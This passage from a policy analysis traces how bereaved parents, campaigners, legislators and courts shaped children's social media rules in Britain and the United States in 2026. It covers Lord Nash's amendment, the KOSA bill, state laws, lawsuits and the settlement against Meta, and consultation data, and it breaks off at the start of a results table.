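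### Lord Nash's amendment

A backbencher's bill rarely becomes law without the government's help. Lord Nash, a Conservative peer and former education minister, instead proposed an amendment to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, which the government itself wanted to pass. It would have raised the minimum age for social media to 16 and made platforms check ages effectively, with 12 months to implement both changes. It would also have required the Chief Medical Officer to write advice for parents. Nash told peers that parents were crying out for "a line in the sand" to use in discussions with their children.

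Pressure on Starmer grew quickly in the days before the vote. On 18 January the BBC reported that more than 60 Labour MPs had urged him to adopt a ban. On 19 January the Guardian reported a letter to him from Esther Ghey, and the government announced a three-month consultation with a ban among the options. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, argued for a ban in the Guardian on 21 January. That day peers defeated the government and added Nash's amendment to the bill.

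The campaigners who worked most closely with Nash came from outside SFC. According to the transcript on Westminster Brief (2026), a site that covers parliament, when the fight was over he thanked two smaller groups, Safe Screens and Health Professionals for Safer Screens, and "above all" 27 bereaved parents, especially Ellen Roome.

MPs removed the amendment on 9 March by 307 votes to 173. The National (2026) reports that they replaced it with a flexible power that would let Kendall restrict or ban children's use of social media and chatbots without a new Act. Both Houses must agree on the same text, so the bill returned to the Lords, where peers voted for a ban again on 25 March, by 266 to 141. A Los Angeles jury had just found that Meta and Google designed addictive products that harmed a 20-year-old (The Independent, *House of Lords backs UK social media ban for under-16s*, 2026). MPs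 rejected the ban again in mid-April, by 256 votes to 150 (The Independent, *MPs reject Lords-backed social media ban for a second time*, 2026).

Nash then dropped his free-standing ban and tried to write an age limit into the government's own power, again with a 12-month deadline. UK Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026) records a government defeat on 20 April, by 284 to 158. Two days later MPs rejected the change by 260 to 161, their third refusal, according to Alliance News' *UK MPs reject social media ban for under-16s for third time* (2026).

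Peers usually give way to the elected House after a few rounds. But the parliamentary session was about to end, and a bill normally falls if the Houses have not agreed on it by then. The government also needed this bill for its schools policy, so a delay would have put more than the social media clauses at risk.

The Lords majorities included peers who disagreed in public about bans and safer design, so their size exaggerates how many wanted a ban. Baroness Harding, a Conservative who had worked on the Online Safety Act, said in the debate of 27 April that she was backing "an amendment that I really do not like" in the hope that it would lead to one she did like, from Baroness Kidron, the founder of 5Rights. Kidron wanted to prohibit manipulative features and give parents a way to seek urgent court orders. She had drafted her motion so that it would drop out if Nash won, and she voted with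 him. Another peer doubted that a ban was the perfect solution but wanted to "concentrate the Government's mind", according to Westminster Brief.

On the same day ministers agreed that the secretary of state "must", rather than "may", use the power once the consultation ended. They still refused to write the age of 16 into the bill, saying this would pre-empt the consultation. Peers backed Nash for a fourth time. That evening the education minister Olivia Bailey told MPs that "under any outcome" of the consultation the government would impose some form of age or functionality restrictions on under-16s. The government also shortened its timetable to at most 21 months, from what Nash had said could be up to 36.

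Nash accepted this on 28 April. The Liberal Democrats wanted a tighter deadline but lost a final vote by 91 to 181. In The Independent's *Fresh breakthrough in plans to curb social media for under-16s in UK* (2026), 21 bereaved parents, including Roome and Ghey, call the commitment "legally binding" and a real victory.

They were only partly right. The Act, which became law on 29 April, obliges ministers to make regulations, but the regulations need not ban anyone under 16. The law firm DLA Piper's *Online Safety Act* (2026) points out that what ministers say in debates creates no legal obligation. Nash told peers that the commitment was exactly what his amendment would have achieved. That was also too generous, since the government could have met the commitment by limiting certain features, without any ban. A peer who opposed a ban asked what the promise meant for people the government was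 still consulting who might disagree with it.

### Bereaved parents on both sides

Ghey and Roome wanted an age limit soon. In her letter, Ghey said her daughter Brianna had been addicted to social media. She said Brianna had developed an eating disorder and harmed herself, and that the content she was seeing had made all of this much worse. Roome and the other parents around Nash presented their campaign as a way to spare other families the same loss. Baroness Benjamin, who met some of them in April, told peers the parents did not accept the government's case for taking more time.

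Ian Russell also wants governments to act quickly. He opposed a ban, even though an age limit of 16 would have covered his daughter Molly when she died. The January statement against a ban, which his foundation, the NSPCC and others signed, proposed an alternative. Platforms would have to enforce the existing minimum age of 13 properly and keep older teenagers away from any feature that is risky at their age. Companies would have to protect children's wellbeing as a condition of offering them a service.

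Much of the disagreement is about whether Ofcom, the online safety regulator, can do its job. Kidron told peers that companies had paid only one fine under the Online Safety Act, of £50,000. Ofcom had imposed larger fines, including £1 million on a pornography company, and a minister said it had about 100 investigations under way. Nash met Ofcom and found its process "long-winded and convoluted". He concluded that companies should have to keep children away from harmful features, because regulators could not be relied on to make those features safe. Russell's side concluded that parliament should strengthen the regulator.

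A weakness in Nash's argument is that Ofcom also has to enforce the ban. An age limit is simpler to check than a duty to make a recommendation system safe for a 14-year-old, so a weak regulator may be better at enforcing the age limit. But if companies can ignore Ofcom on one, they can probably ignore it on the other, and Kidron warned that Ofcom was getting more duties without the power to enforce them.

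### The ban and its terms

On 15 June Starmer announced the ban at a press conference in Downing Street, which 18 of SFC's regional leaders attended. He hoped the rules would pass by Christmas and take effect early in 2027, according to *Keir Starmer announces forthcoming ban on social media for under-16s* (Hickey, 2026).

Kendall's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), published its plans for 16- and 17-year-olds in July. Companies and some families shared the charities' worry about sudden exposure at 16. DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) therefore proposed that platforms, by default, block these users between midnight and 6am, mute their notifications overnight and turn off autoplay and personalised feeds. Teenagers would be able to change all of these settings. The Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, agreed to fund independent studies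 of how the ban affects young people's mental health.

By the time the regulations reached parliament on 8 December, Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister. The minister responsible, Lisa Nandy, had said a year earlier that there were no current plans to copy Australia. The regulations would apply from 26 May 2027, and parliament was expected to approve them (Smalley, 2026, *UK unveils rules to ban children under 16 from social media*).

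The rules cover a service if its users can see one another's content and it has an infinite feed. A service without an infinite feed is also covered if it combines prominent interaction between users with persuasive features such as likes, stories that expire or recommendation algorithms. Ofcom will publish the list of services in May. The UK government expects the list to include YouTube, X, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, Threads and Twitch, and in December the government added Discord and Pinterest. Australia had left Discord out. Messaging apps are exempt, as are educational, health and music services such as Duolingo, Strava and Spotify.

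The government promised a second set of regulations by May 2027. Under-16s would lose livestreaming and contact with strangers on any service, including games, unless the company can show that it manages the risk safely. Russell's foundation, the NSPCC and SFC had jointly asked for a similar proof of safety in May 2026. The regulations would also address an objection that the Labour MP Emily Darlington had raised in March. Her survey of 500 teenagers aged 14 to 16 in Milton Keynes found that most of the approaches from strangers and damaging material came through YouTube and Roblox, a gaming platform that many definitions of social media leave out.

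Older teenagers will get the overnight curfew and have autoplay switched off by default. In July the government also promised to switch off personalised feeds, but the December list of further rules does not include this.

### What moved ministers

Campaigners made similar requests in 2025 without success, although SFC already had its local groups and email tool. By January 2026, Australia's law was in force, Badenoch and dozens of Labour MPs wanted a British version, and peers had a bill they could attach it to. Parents' pressure alone therefore can't explain the change, although it may have helped bring about some of these developments.

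SFC says that the government "responded" to its supporters' emails by launching the consultation. This is possible, since the emails came first. But the government announced the consultation a day after the Labour MPs' letter became public and two days before a vote in the Lords, and either is a more immediate reason. The emails may have helped to produce the letter, since MPs notice when hundreds of constituents write about the same thing, but confirming that would require testimony from the MPs who signed it.

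The evidence that Nash and his allies influenced what happened in April is stronger, because the bill's text changed as peers kept voting against the government. Ministers had first offered a progress report within six months and no duty to act. By 28 April they had accepted a duty to act, a report within three months and a deadline for regulations. Baroness Smith of Malvern, an education minister, told peers that their sincerity had "materially shaped the Government's approach". She had reason to flatter peers whose votes the government needed, but the changes to the bill support her claim. Roome and the other bereaved parents share in that influence to the extent that they helped Nash keep his majority, as he thought they did.

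The government had still not decided on a ban. On 27 April Nash read out Starmer's earlier remarks that harmful algorithms "must go", that there was "an overwhelming case" for acting, and that he would act within "months, not years". None of these remarks mentioned an age limit. Starmer seems to have settled on a full ban between then and 15 June, so the most relevant evidence comes from those seven weeks.

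Expert advice doesn't explain the choice. The government set up a panel of academics, which first met on 5 May. According to its minutes, in the UK government's *Expert Panel for Growing up in the Online World* (2026), the panel found no clear evidence for any single best age threshold. It also advised caution about the evidence from Australia, where fewer young people reported having accounts but the cause was uncertain. The panel did not tell ministers to reject a ban, and its view that the average harm is small, with greater danger for some children, could be used to argue for or against one.

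MPs on the Commons science committee heard something similar from academics, who told them there was very little scientific evidence that phones were harming children (Nield, 2026, *'Neuroscience can't pinpoint an exact age'*). Even supporters of a ban were unsure what the minimum age should be. Becky Foljambe, the GP who founded Health Professionals for Safer Screens, told the committee that 16 was the cut-off "we seem to be working with". A third of the 340 health professionals her group had surveyed thought 16 was too low.

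The government's stated reasons were much closer to what parents' groups had been saying. Frank Young, who runs Parentkind, gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in March, and its chair pressed him for studies when he cited polls. His main argument in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) was that a law would give parents clarity. He said a parent could refuse and blame parliament, which made MPs "the bad guys", while curfews and further regulation would leave parents to do the policing. In DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the progress statement that accompanied the June announcement, Kendall says that a clear line will help to put power back in parents' hands and "set a new normal". She also cites the nine in ten parents who wanted a ban among those who chose to answer the consultation.

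This resemblance is good evidence that the campaigners supplied the argument, but weaker evidence that they caused the decision. A government that wanted a ban for other reasons would still have needed a similar argument, and the scientific evidence did not support a stronger one.

Starmer also had political reasons to act. Khan reports in *Starmer takes a big swing at social media ‘game changer’*, a column written in late May, that Starmer's party expected a challenge to his leadership. A by-election in Makerfield was due on 18 June, three days after the eventual announcement. Two possible successors, Angela Rayner and Wes Streeting, had already backed a ban. One Labour MP told Khan that Starmer's government had been too incremental and that this was a chance to show he had learned. People close to Starmer were talking about his legacy.

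The leadership fight explains the haste, and perhaps why he chose a ban over limits on particular features, but not why he acted at all. Khan had heard him promise parents in February, before his position weakened so badly, that he would act, and Bailey's commitment to restrictions also came before the column. Rayner and Streeting presumably chose this issue because they thought it was popular with the public and their party. If parents' organising helped make it popular, the leadership contest was one of the ways parents had influence.

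The Conservatives mattered most early on. Nash gave the campaigners a way into a bill that had to pass, and Badenoch made it politically safe for Labour to act, since her party could hardly attack a ban it had asked for. The Conservatives could not have forced a ban through, because the government won all three Commons votes by about 100 or more. In late April the Conservative frontbench accepted Labour's compromise, and the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones complained that they had "effectively laid down their arms". Seven weeks later Starmer went further than the compromise required, although parliament had not defeated the government again.

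Australia's influence is the easiest to document. Kendall told MPs in January that the consultation would look closely at Australia. By September the culture department, DCMS, had taken over the policy, and its *Fact sheet* (2026) said the government planned "to use the same model". Australia probably supplied the age of 16 and the idea of penalising companies. It also showed ministers that a government could pass such a law and survive it, which British campaigners could not do themselves.

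Burnham kept the policy and named two more platforms, though he could have dropped it or settled for limits on certain features, as Russell's allies would have preferred. By then Labour's main leadership contenders, the Conservative leader and most of the parents who had answered the consultation supported a ban, so any prime minister would have found it difficult to oppose one. Creating that difficulty was probably the greatest effect of the parents' campaigns, though it is also the hardest to separate from the effect of Australia's example.

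## The United States: Congress, the states and the courts

American parents and their allies sought change from Congress, state legislatures and the courts at the same time, often through different organisations. British campaigners, by contrast, had to change the mind of one government, which had a large majority in the House of Commons. A US federal law must pass both chambers of Congress, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. State legislatures can act faster and control the public schools, but platforms can challenge state laws under the First Amendment as limits on speech. Courts can order changes without a new law if a family or a state attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, wins a case.

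### Bereaved parents and the Kids Online Safety Act

In Washington, parents mainly wanted the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced in February 2022. Its central provision is a duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable care, when designing features such as recommendations and notifications, to prevent and reduce certain harms to minors, including eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, compulsive use and sexual exploitation. The bill sets no minimum age and is closer to what Ian Russell wants in Britain than to Lord Nash's ban.

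The bill's best-known advocates were parents whose children had died. Twenty such families formed Parents for Safe Online Spaces, or ParentsSOS, with support from Fairplay, a charity that campaigns against marketing to children. Maurine Molak's son David killed himself at 16 after months of online bullying. Kristin Bride's son Carson, also 16, killed himself after classmates harassed him through anonymous messaging apps. Fairplay's staff knew how Congress worked, and the families could tell senators what had happened to their children. At a Senate hearing on 31 January 2024, parents sat behind Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holding up photographs of their children. When a senator pressed him to apologise, he stood up, turned round and apologised to them.

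Two weeks later the bill's sponsors announced that more than 60 senators supported it. The hearing probably helped, but the sponsors also published a new text that day to address an objection that had cost them support. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends free expression online, had argued that a platform with a legal duty to prevent anxiety or depression would remove anything a regulator might blame, including advice for gay and transgender teenagers. Earlier drafts let state attorneys general enforce the duty, so an official in a conservative state could have decided what counted as harmful. Blackburn had added to the worry in 2023 by listing protecting children from transgender influence among her priorities, although her office said this was separate from the bill.

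The new text left enforcement of the duty of care to the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, and tied the duty more closely to design features. Several LGBTQ organisations, including GLAAD and the Trevor Project, then dropped their opposition. The two civil-liberties groups remained opposed, because a president can influence the commission too. The Senate passed the bill on 30 July 2024 by 91 votes to 3.

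Republican leaders in the House of Representatives then held up the bill. A House committee approved a narrower version that September, but the speaker, Mike Johnson, did not bring it to a vote. He and other Republicans said they supported its purpose but worried about free speech, and some feared that officials would use the duty of care against conservatives. LGBTQ groups had feared that officials would use it against them. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, called the bill unconstitutional, while Microsoft, Snap and X supported it. Meta spent more than $24 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2024. It is hard to say how much the lobbying mattered, because a member whom Meta had persuaded would have given the same public reasons as one who sincerely feared censorship.

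The House passed its own package in June 2026, by 267 votes to 117. It left out the duty of care, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Blumenthal had already called the revised House text "dead in the Senate". Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* notes that several senators considered the package "toothless". There was also a dispute over pre-emption, a federal law's power to override state laws on the same subject. A House draft of December 2025 would have displaced many state protections, and parents' groups said that having no law would be better.

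On 5 August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee voted unanimously to send its own version of KOSA to the Senate floor (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). That version still requires platforms to use "reasonable care" to avoid harming minors (MediaPost, 2026, *Senate Panel Advances Kids Safety Bills*). The vote put KOSA roughly where it had been two years earlier, except that the House now had a rival bill. If the two chambers do not pass the same bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, both bills will lapse and their sponsors will have to start again.

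The parents could meet almost any senator they wanted, and Zuckerberg had access too. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) includes a photograph of him at the Capitol on 26 March 2026, after a meeting in the office of the Senate majority leader, John Thune. A Los Angeles jury had found against Meta the day before. As with News Corp's editors in Australia, access does not prove influence, for him or for the parents.

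### Schools and age limits in the states

School phone rules spread much faster. Florida passed the first statewide restriction in 2023. By the start of the 2025–26 school year, 35 states had laws or rules limiting phones in schools, and New Jersey passed an all-day ban in January 2026. About half of the 35 barred phones for the whole school day, though Florida and Georgia did so only up to eighth grade, when pupils are about 14. Some barred them only during lessons, and others only told school districts to adopt a policy.

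Both parties supported these laws, which cost little and gave teachers something they had been asking for. The laws also had no well-funded opponent. Rules on phone use in public schools place no duty on Meta or TikTok, so the companies had little reason to sue. Most legislatures acted before there was research on how the rules affected pupils (see "What school phone bans and Australia's age limit have done").

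Mothers Against Media Addiction (MAMA) is the clearest example of parents organising state by state. Julie Scelfo, a former New York Times journalist, founded it on the model of Mothers Against Drunk Driving, whose local chapters helped to change American drinking laws in the 1980s. Its members protested outside Meta's New York offices in March 2024. That June, New York's legislature passed the SAFE for Kids Act, which bars platforms from giving minors algorithmic feeds without a parent's permission, and in 2025 the state adopted an all-day school phone ban. MAMA and others lobbied for both. The idea for the feeds law did not come from MAMA, since the state's attorney general and governor had promoted it since 2023, before MAMA's public launch. The phone ban is stronger evidence of MAMA's influence, although teachers' unions also wanted it.

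New York's law on social media feeds cannot take effect until the attorney general finishes writing its rules, and she published a first draft only in September 2025. Other state laws on platforms faced a greater obstacle in the courts.

States tried two kinds of law. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 copied a British code that Baroness Kidron had championed, and it would have made companies assess the risks their services pose to children. Other states restricted accounts by age. Utah and Arkansas required parental consent in 2023. In March 2024, the day before *The Anxious Generation* came out, Florida's governor signed a law that bars children under 14 from having accounts and requires parental consent at 14 and 15.

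NetChoice sued over nearly all of these laws. Its argument rests on Supreme Court decisions that minors, like adults, have a right to receive speech. If a law singles out speech because of its content, the state must show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and few laws survive that test. A law that treats news sites or games differently from social media may count as singling out content. Age checks also burden adults, who must prove their age before they can speak or read. Federal judges blocked California's code in 2023 and again in 2025. A judge struck down the Arkansas law in March 2025, and others blocked laws in Ohio, Georgia and Utah.

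Since mid-2025 the states have done better in court. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites, using a less demanding test. That August it let Mississippi enforce its social media law while the case continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In November an appeals court did the same for Florida's age limit. In August 2026, according to PPC Land (2026), an advertising news site, a federal judge ruled in a California case that algorithmic feeds for minors are not protected speech. If higher courts agree, states could regulate feeds much more freely. However, platforms have so far won most of the final judgments, and these recent decisions are mostly about what a state may do while a case is pending.

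### Coalitions that speak for parents

Meta has also used parents' voices. The Washington Post reported in March 2022 that Meta had hired Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, to turn the public against TikTok. The firm helped place opinion articles and letters in local newspapers, including some from people worried about children. These pieces did not mention Meta.

A later example is the Digital Childhood Alliance, which presents itself as a coalition of family and child-safety groups. It promotes laws requiring Apple's and Google's app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's approval before a minor downloads an app. Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed such laws in 2025, though a judge blocked the Texas one that December. The alliance's director told Louisiana legislators that technology companies gave it money but declined to name them. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that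 Meta was among them.

The proposal suits Meta because it moves the cost, and much of the blame when a child gets through, to Apple and Google. Meta says in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that it will keep advocating for app-store laws. Apple and Google have lobbied against them, and PPC Land reports that Google's privacy policy director argued in 2025 that the laws would give millions of developers detailed data on users' ages.

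Members of an industry-funded coalition can still be sincere. Many of the conservative groups in the alliance had wanted age checks for years, and some parents find a single check at the app store more convenient than one for every app. But legislators who hear from the alliance cannot easily tell what parents would have put first without Meta's money. One useful test is whether a group ever asks for something against its funder's interests. ParentsSOS asks for a duty of care that would bind every large platform, and its partner Fairplay takes no corporate donations.

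The National PTA, the largest association of American parents and teachers, is a more ambiguous case. It has worked on online safety programmes with Meta as a sponsor, and it praised Instagram's Teen Accounts when Meta launched them in 2024. But it is a membership organisation with its own elected leaders, and it supported KOSA, a bill that Meta did not want.

### Suing over the product

For a long time, grieving families had little chance in court because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. It stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. On the usual reading, a mother who sues a platform because a stranger's video led to her child's death is asking the court to do that.

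Lawyers got around Section 230 by suing over how a product was designed instead of what its users posted. The parents of two boys who had died in a high-speed car crash sued Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed. They argued that the filter and Snapchat's system of rewards together encouraged reckless driving. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the case, *Lemmon v. Snap*, go ahead because the complaint was about what Snap had built and did not depend on anyone's message. Judges now ask where the duty that the company allegedly broke comes from. Section 230 applies if the duty comes from being a publisher, but not if it is the ordinary duty not to sell a dangerous product.

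Another bereaved mother, Tawainna Anderson, won an appeal against TikTok in 2024 on a different argument. TikTok's algorithm had recommended a "blackout challenge" video to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. The appeals court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, and that Section 230 protects platforms only for other people's speech. Platforms challenging state laws argue that their feeds are their own speech, protected by the First Amendment, but under this ruling that argument weakens their Section 230 defence. Courts have not settled how far platforms can rely on both defences.

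Campaigners' influence is easier to see in these cases than in Congress, because a court can set a precedent only after someone sues, and in both cases a parent did. But suing over design limits what a family can argue. Many parents, including Ian Russell, blame particular posts about suicide or dieting, and a jury in a design case may have to ignore those posts.

### What the companies' own documents added

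Design claims need evidence that a company knew its product was dangerous. Much of that evidence began with Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who copied thousands of pages of internal research. The Wall Street Journal started publishing stories based on them in September 2021. Facebook researchers had written on one slide that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company correctly objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. Even so, the research suggested that the company had been studying a problem it played down in public.

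Haugen testified to the Senate in October 2021, and senators introduced KOSA four months later. Attorneys general began a joint investigation of Instagram that November. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) traces the states' case back to the Journal's reports. Haugen therefore did much to start two of the three routes, the bill in Congress and the states' case, well before Haidt's book, MAMA or ParentsSOS existed.

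Lawsuits then revealed far more than Haugen had taken, because a judge can order a company to hand over its files. In the state attorney general's case, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes an internal Meta test from June 2019, in which staff reported that "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens". In a 2020 chat, an employee attributed 80% of the adult–child connections that broke Meta's rules to the feature "People You May Know". A May 2020 presentation linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time on the app. In 2022 staff estimated that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviours associated with problematic use.

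These documents are better evidence of what Meta knew than of how much harm it did. Internal researchers look for problems, and lawyers choose the most damaging pages as exhibits. But a jury deciding whether a company misled parents mainly needs to know what the company knew, and the documents were more useful for that than any outside study.

### Los Angeles and Santa Fe

The first jury trial over whether social media is addictive by design opened in Los Angeles in early 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court by her initials, KGM, had started on YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and said that her addiction to them had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants. Her lawyers blamed infinite feeds, autoplay and notifications. Because of Section 230, the judge told jurors to disregard the content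 she had seen and decide only whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*).

Meta pointed to the plaintiff's turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had named social media as the cause. YouTube said she had spent about a minute a day on its short videos. On 25 March the jury found both companies negligent. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%. Only nine of the 12 jurors had to agree, and two consistently dissented.

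Bereaved parents attended the trial, though they had no formal part in the case. Lori Schott, whose daughter Annalee killed herself at 18, told a reporter that the verdict was less a victory than a validation and called on Congress to act. In February campaigners had displayed pictures of 50 children who had died on giant model smartphones in Los Angeles (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). Jurors are supposed to ignore such displays, and nothing suggests that this one affected the verdict.

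The $6 million in KGM's case is trivial to Meta or Google, but the case mattered because it was a bellwether, a trial that both sides use to estimate what similar cases are worth. In July 2026 the big platforms faced more than 3,000 individual complaints, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Nears Settlement of Addiction Case Ahead of Jury Trial* (2026). At $6 million each, those would total about $18 billion. That total is unlikely, since many plaintiffs will have weaker cases, but the risk explains why the companies have settled so many of them. In May all four companies settled with a school district in Breathitt County, Kentucky, whose case was the first of about 1,200 similar ones, as Fortune (2026) reports. The US District Court for the Northern District of California had refused to dismiss the case before trial in its *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order* (2026). In October Meta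 settled with two more young women, one of them an 18-year-old who had also sued Snap, according to CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial* (2026).

The companies have mostly kept the settlement terms private. Such settlements compensate the people who sued but require no product changes that the public can check. The Los Angeles verdict is not final. The trial judge declined to overturn it, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

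New Mexico went further because a state can ask for more than compensation. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 for deceiving the public and for creating a public nuisance, a legal term for an activity that damages the health or safety of a whole community. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) explains that the complaint deliberately targeted how Meta designed its products and avoided treating it as a publisher. On 24 March 2026, a day before the Los Angeles verdict, a Santa Fe jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law and imposed the maximum $5,000 for each, or $375 million. The judge had told jurors to count the under-18s whose use of the platform resulted from Meta's failure to inform them properly of its risks. The jury's count equals nearly two-fifths of Instagram's monthly teenage users in the state in March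 2024.

In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on the nuisance claim after a second trial, held without a jury. He compared Meta's platforms to factories and their harms to pollution. He accepted that New Mexico's teenagers have many other troubles, that more American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok every day than Instagram, and that Snapchat is the app criminals use most for sextortion. In his view this didn't excuse Meta, because a polluter must clean up its share even if others pollute too. School staff had also told him that Instagram caused them more trouble than other apps. The legal test, whether Meta was a "substantial factor" in the harm, is easier to meet than the one researchers use to estimate how much harm social media causes, so the ruling doesn't settle their disagreements.

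Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state had wanted a 15-year programme, but he refused, saying it would treat harms that do not yet exist. He also limited under-18s to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram. PPC Land reports that the order bars most notifications at night and during school hours, and requires like counts to be hidden unless a parent agrees to show them. Meta said it would appeal. The measures apply only in New Mexico, and the order set no deadline for introducing them, according to PBS (2026).

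A photograph in Hendrix (2026), *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, shows a group of mothers standing beside Torrez at a news conference when the second trial opened. The mothers helped present the case to the public, but the ruling rests on internal documents and testimony from expert witnesses, school staff and investigators.

### Meta's settlement with the states

On 18 August 2026 a larger trial began in Oakland, California, in a case that 29 states had brought against Meta in 2023. Meta said in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts thought unlikely or impossible. Eight days into the trial, before Zuckerberg had testified, Meta and the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories announced a settlement. That day, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed it as a consent judgment,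 an agreement that a court can enforce. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18 in those states:

- a limit of two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, and a block from midnight to 6am, both of which only a parent can lift
- no notifications from 10pm to 7am or during school hours, with some exceptions
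- no like counts and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- the option of a feed that an algorithm has not personalised
- age assurance to find teenagers who claim to be adults and to remove children under 13
- an independent auditor, who reports on whether Meta complies

PPC Land read the agreement and found details that the announcements left out. Messaging doesn't count towards the two-hour daily limit, and neither do videos of 22 minutes or longer. The daily limit and the night block have to last only five years unless Meta's rivals adopt similar ones, while most other terms run for ten. Meta must have the main changes in place by late February 2027, so teenagers may not have noticed any of them by early December 2026. The auditor's first public summary will come later still.

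Parents can lift the two-hour limit, though it is stricter than New Mexico's 90 hours a month, or three hours a day. Fortune (2026) reports that Torrez called the settlement historic but weaker than what his own state had won. Haidt's objection to consent laws could also be raised against the parental opt-out, though it may matter less here because parents have to act to remove the limit and many will leave it in place.

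California put the agreement's total at up to $17 billion and Meta put it at about $18 billion, apparently because Meta included a separate sum for Texas. PPC Land calculated from the agreement's schedules that Meta must pay between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion over ten years. Even the higher figure averages less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue a year. The $5 billion difference between the two figures depends largely on whether Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent limits and whether the most profitable of them pay comparable sums. If they accept the limits, Meta's daily limit falls to an hour per app and its night block grows to nine hours.

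This condition gives the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's rivals and gives Meta a reason to want rules that bind those companies. The limits on rivals can come from a settlement, a voluntary commitment with outside audits, or a federal or state law. So Meta's lobbyists may support some of the legislation parents have been asking for, at least where it applies to TikTok and YouTube.

### How fast each route worked

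School phone laws were quickest, reaching 35 states little more than two years after Florida's. Age limits took only a few months to pass in each state, but litigation has kept many of them from taking effect. New Mexico's case took 32 months from the complaint to the judge's order. The other states' case took 34 months from lawsuit to settlement, or nearly five years counting from the investigation, which the Virginia Attorney General dates to 2021. KOSA was still not law four and a half years after its introduction, when the Senate committee approved it again.

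Congress was the slowest to act. Parents had won over the public and nearly all senators, but neither could make House leaders hold a vote. Politicians can't block a court case in the same way, and if the evidence is strong enough, the company must defend the case or settle. That may be why the strictest national rules came through litigation, where documents, subpoenas and the risk of a huge penalty mattered more than parents' campaigning. Still, elected attorneys general had reason to know that the issue was popular, and parents probably helped to make it so.

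Court orders bind only the companies that lose or settle. The consent judgment covers two apps, and TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat can continue as before in most states. Sacha Haworth directs the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. She welcomed the settlement but told India Currents that permanent rules for every platform are "something only Congress can do". Judges also hesitate to write policy. Biedscheid declined to order strict age verification in New Mexico and left that choice to the legislature, which Torrez has now asked to require it.

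## Polls, petitions and consultation responses

British and Australian ministers defended their age limits partly by citing how many parents wanted them, and campaigners offered signatures and emails as proof of their strength. These figures measure different things. A representative survey estimates what the public thinks by questioning a sample chosen to resemble the population. An open consultation shows the views of people who cared enough to respond. Petitions and template emails show how many people an organisation can persuade to do something that takes a few seconds. Even a very high figure doesn't show that a campaign changed anyone's mind, because people may already have agreed with it.

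### Who answered the British consultation

The consultation that ran from March to May 2026, before Starmer announced the ban, produced all three kinds of evidence. DSIT counted 116,211 responses. More than half, 68,763, came through open online questionnaires, including a short one for parents that drew 39,116 answers. Campaign emails with identical or nearly identical wording made up another 33,141, and there were 279 individual emails. The other 14,028, about one in eight, came from representative panels of parents and young people, which the research company Savanta surveyed for DSIT.

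DSIT warned that only the panels allow conclusions about the whole country. Only people who knew about the consultation and wanted to take part answered the open questionnaires, and DSIT acknowledges in its *Summary of evidence document* (2026) that too few poorer families did. Of those who gave their occupation in the long questionnaire, 68% worked with children in education. Some people may appear more than once, since a parent could fill in both questionnaires and send a campaign email.

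Campaigns affected the open questionnaires too. In its *Quickstart guide*, Smartphone Free Childhood (SFC) asked supporters to answer the survey and to recruit grandparents, teachers and older children to do the same. The answers from 39,116 parents therefore partly reflect SFC's reach, though nobody can say how many heard about the survey through SFC.

Savanta put the same questions to the panels and to the people who answered the short open surveys. Savanta's *Children's Wellbeing Online* gives these results:

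| | Representative panel | Open survey |
|---|---|---|
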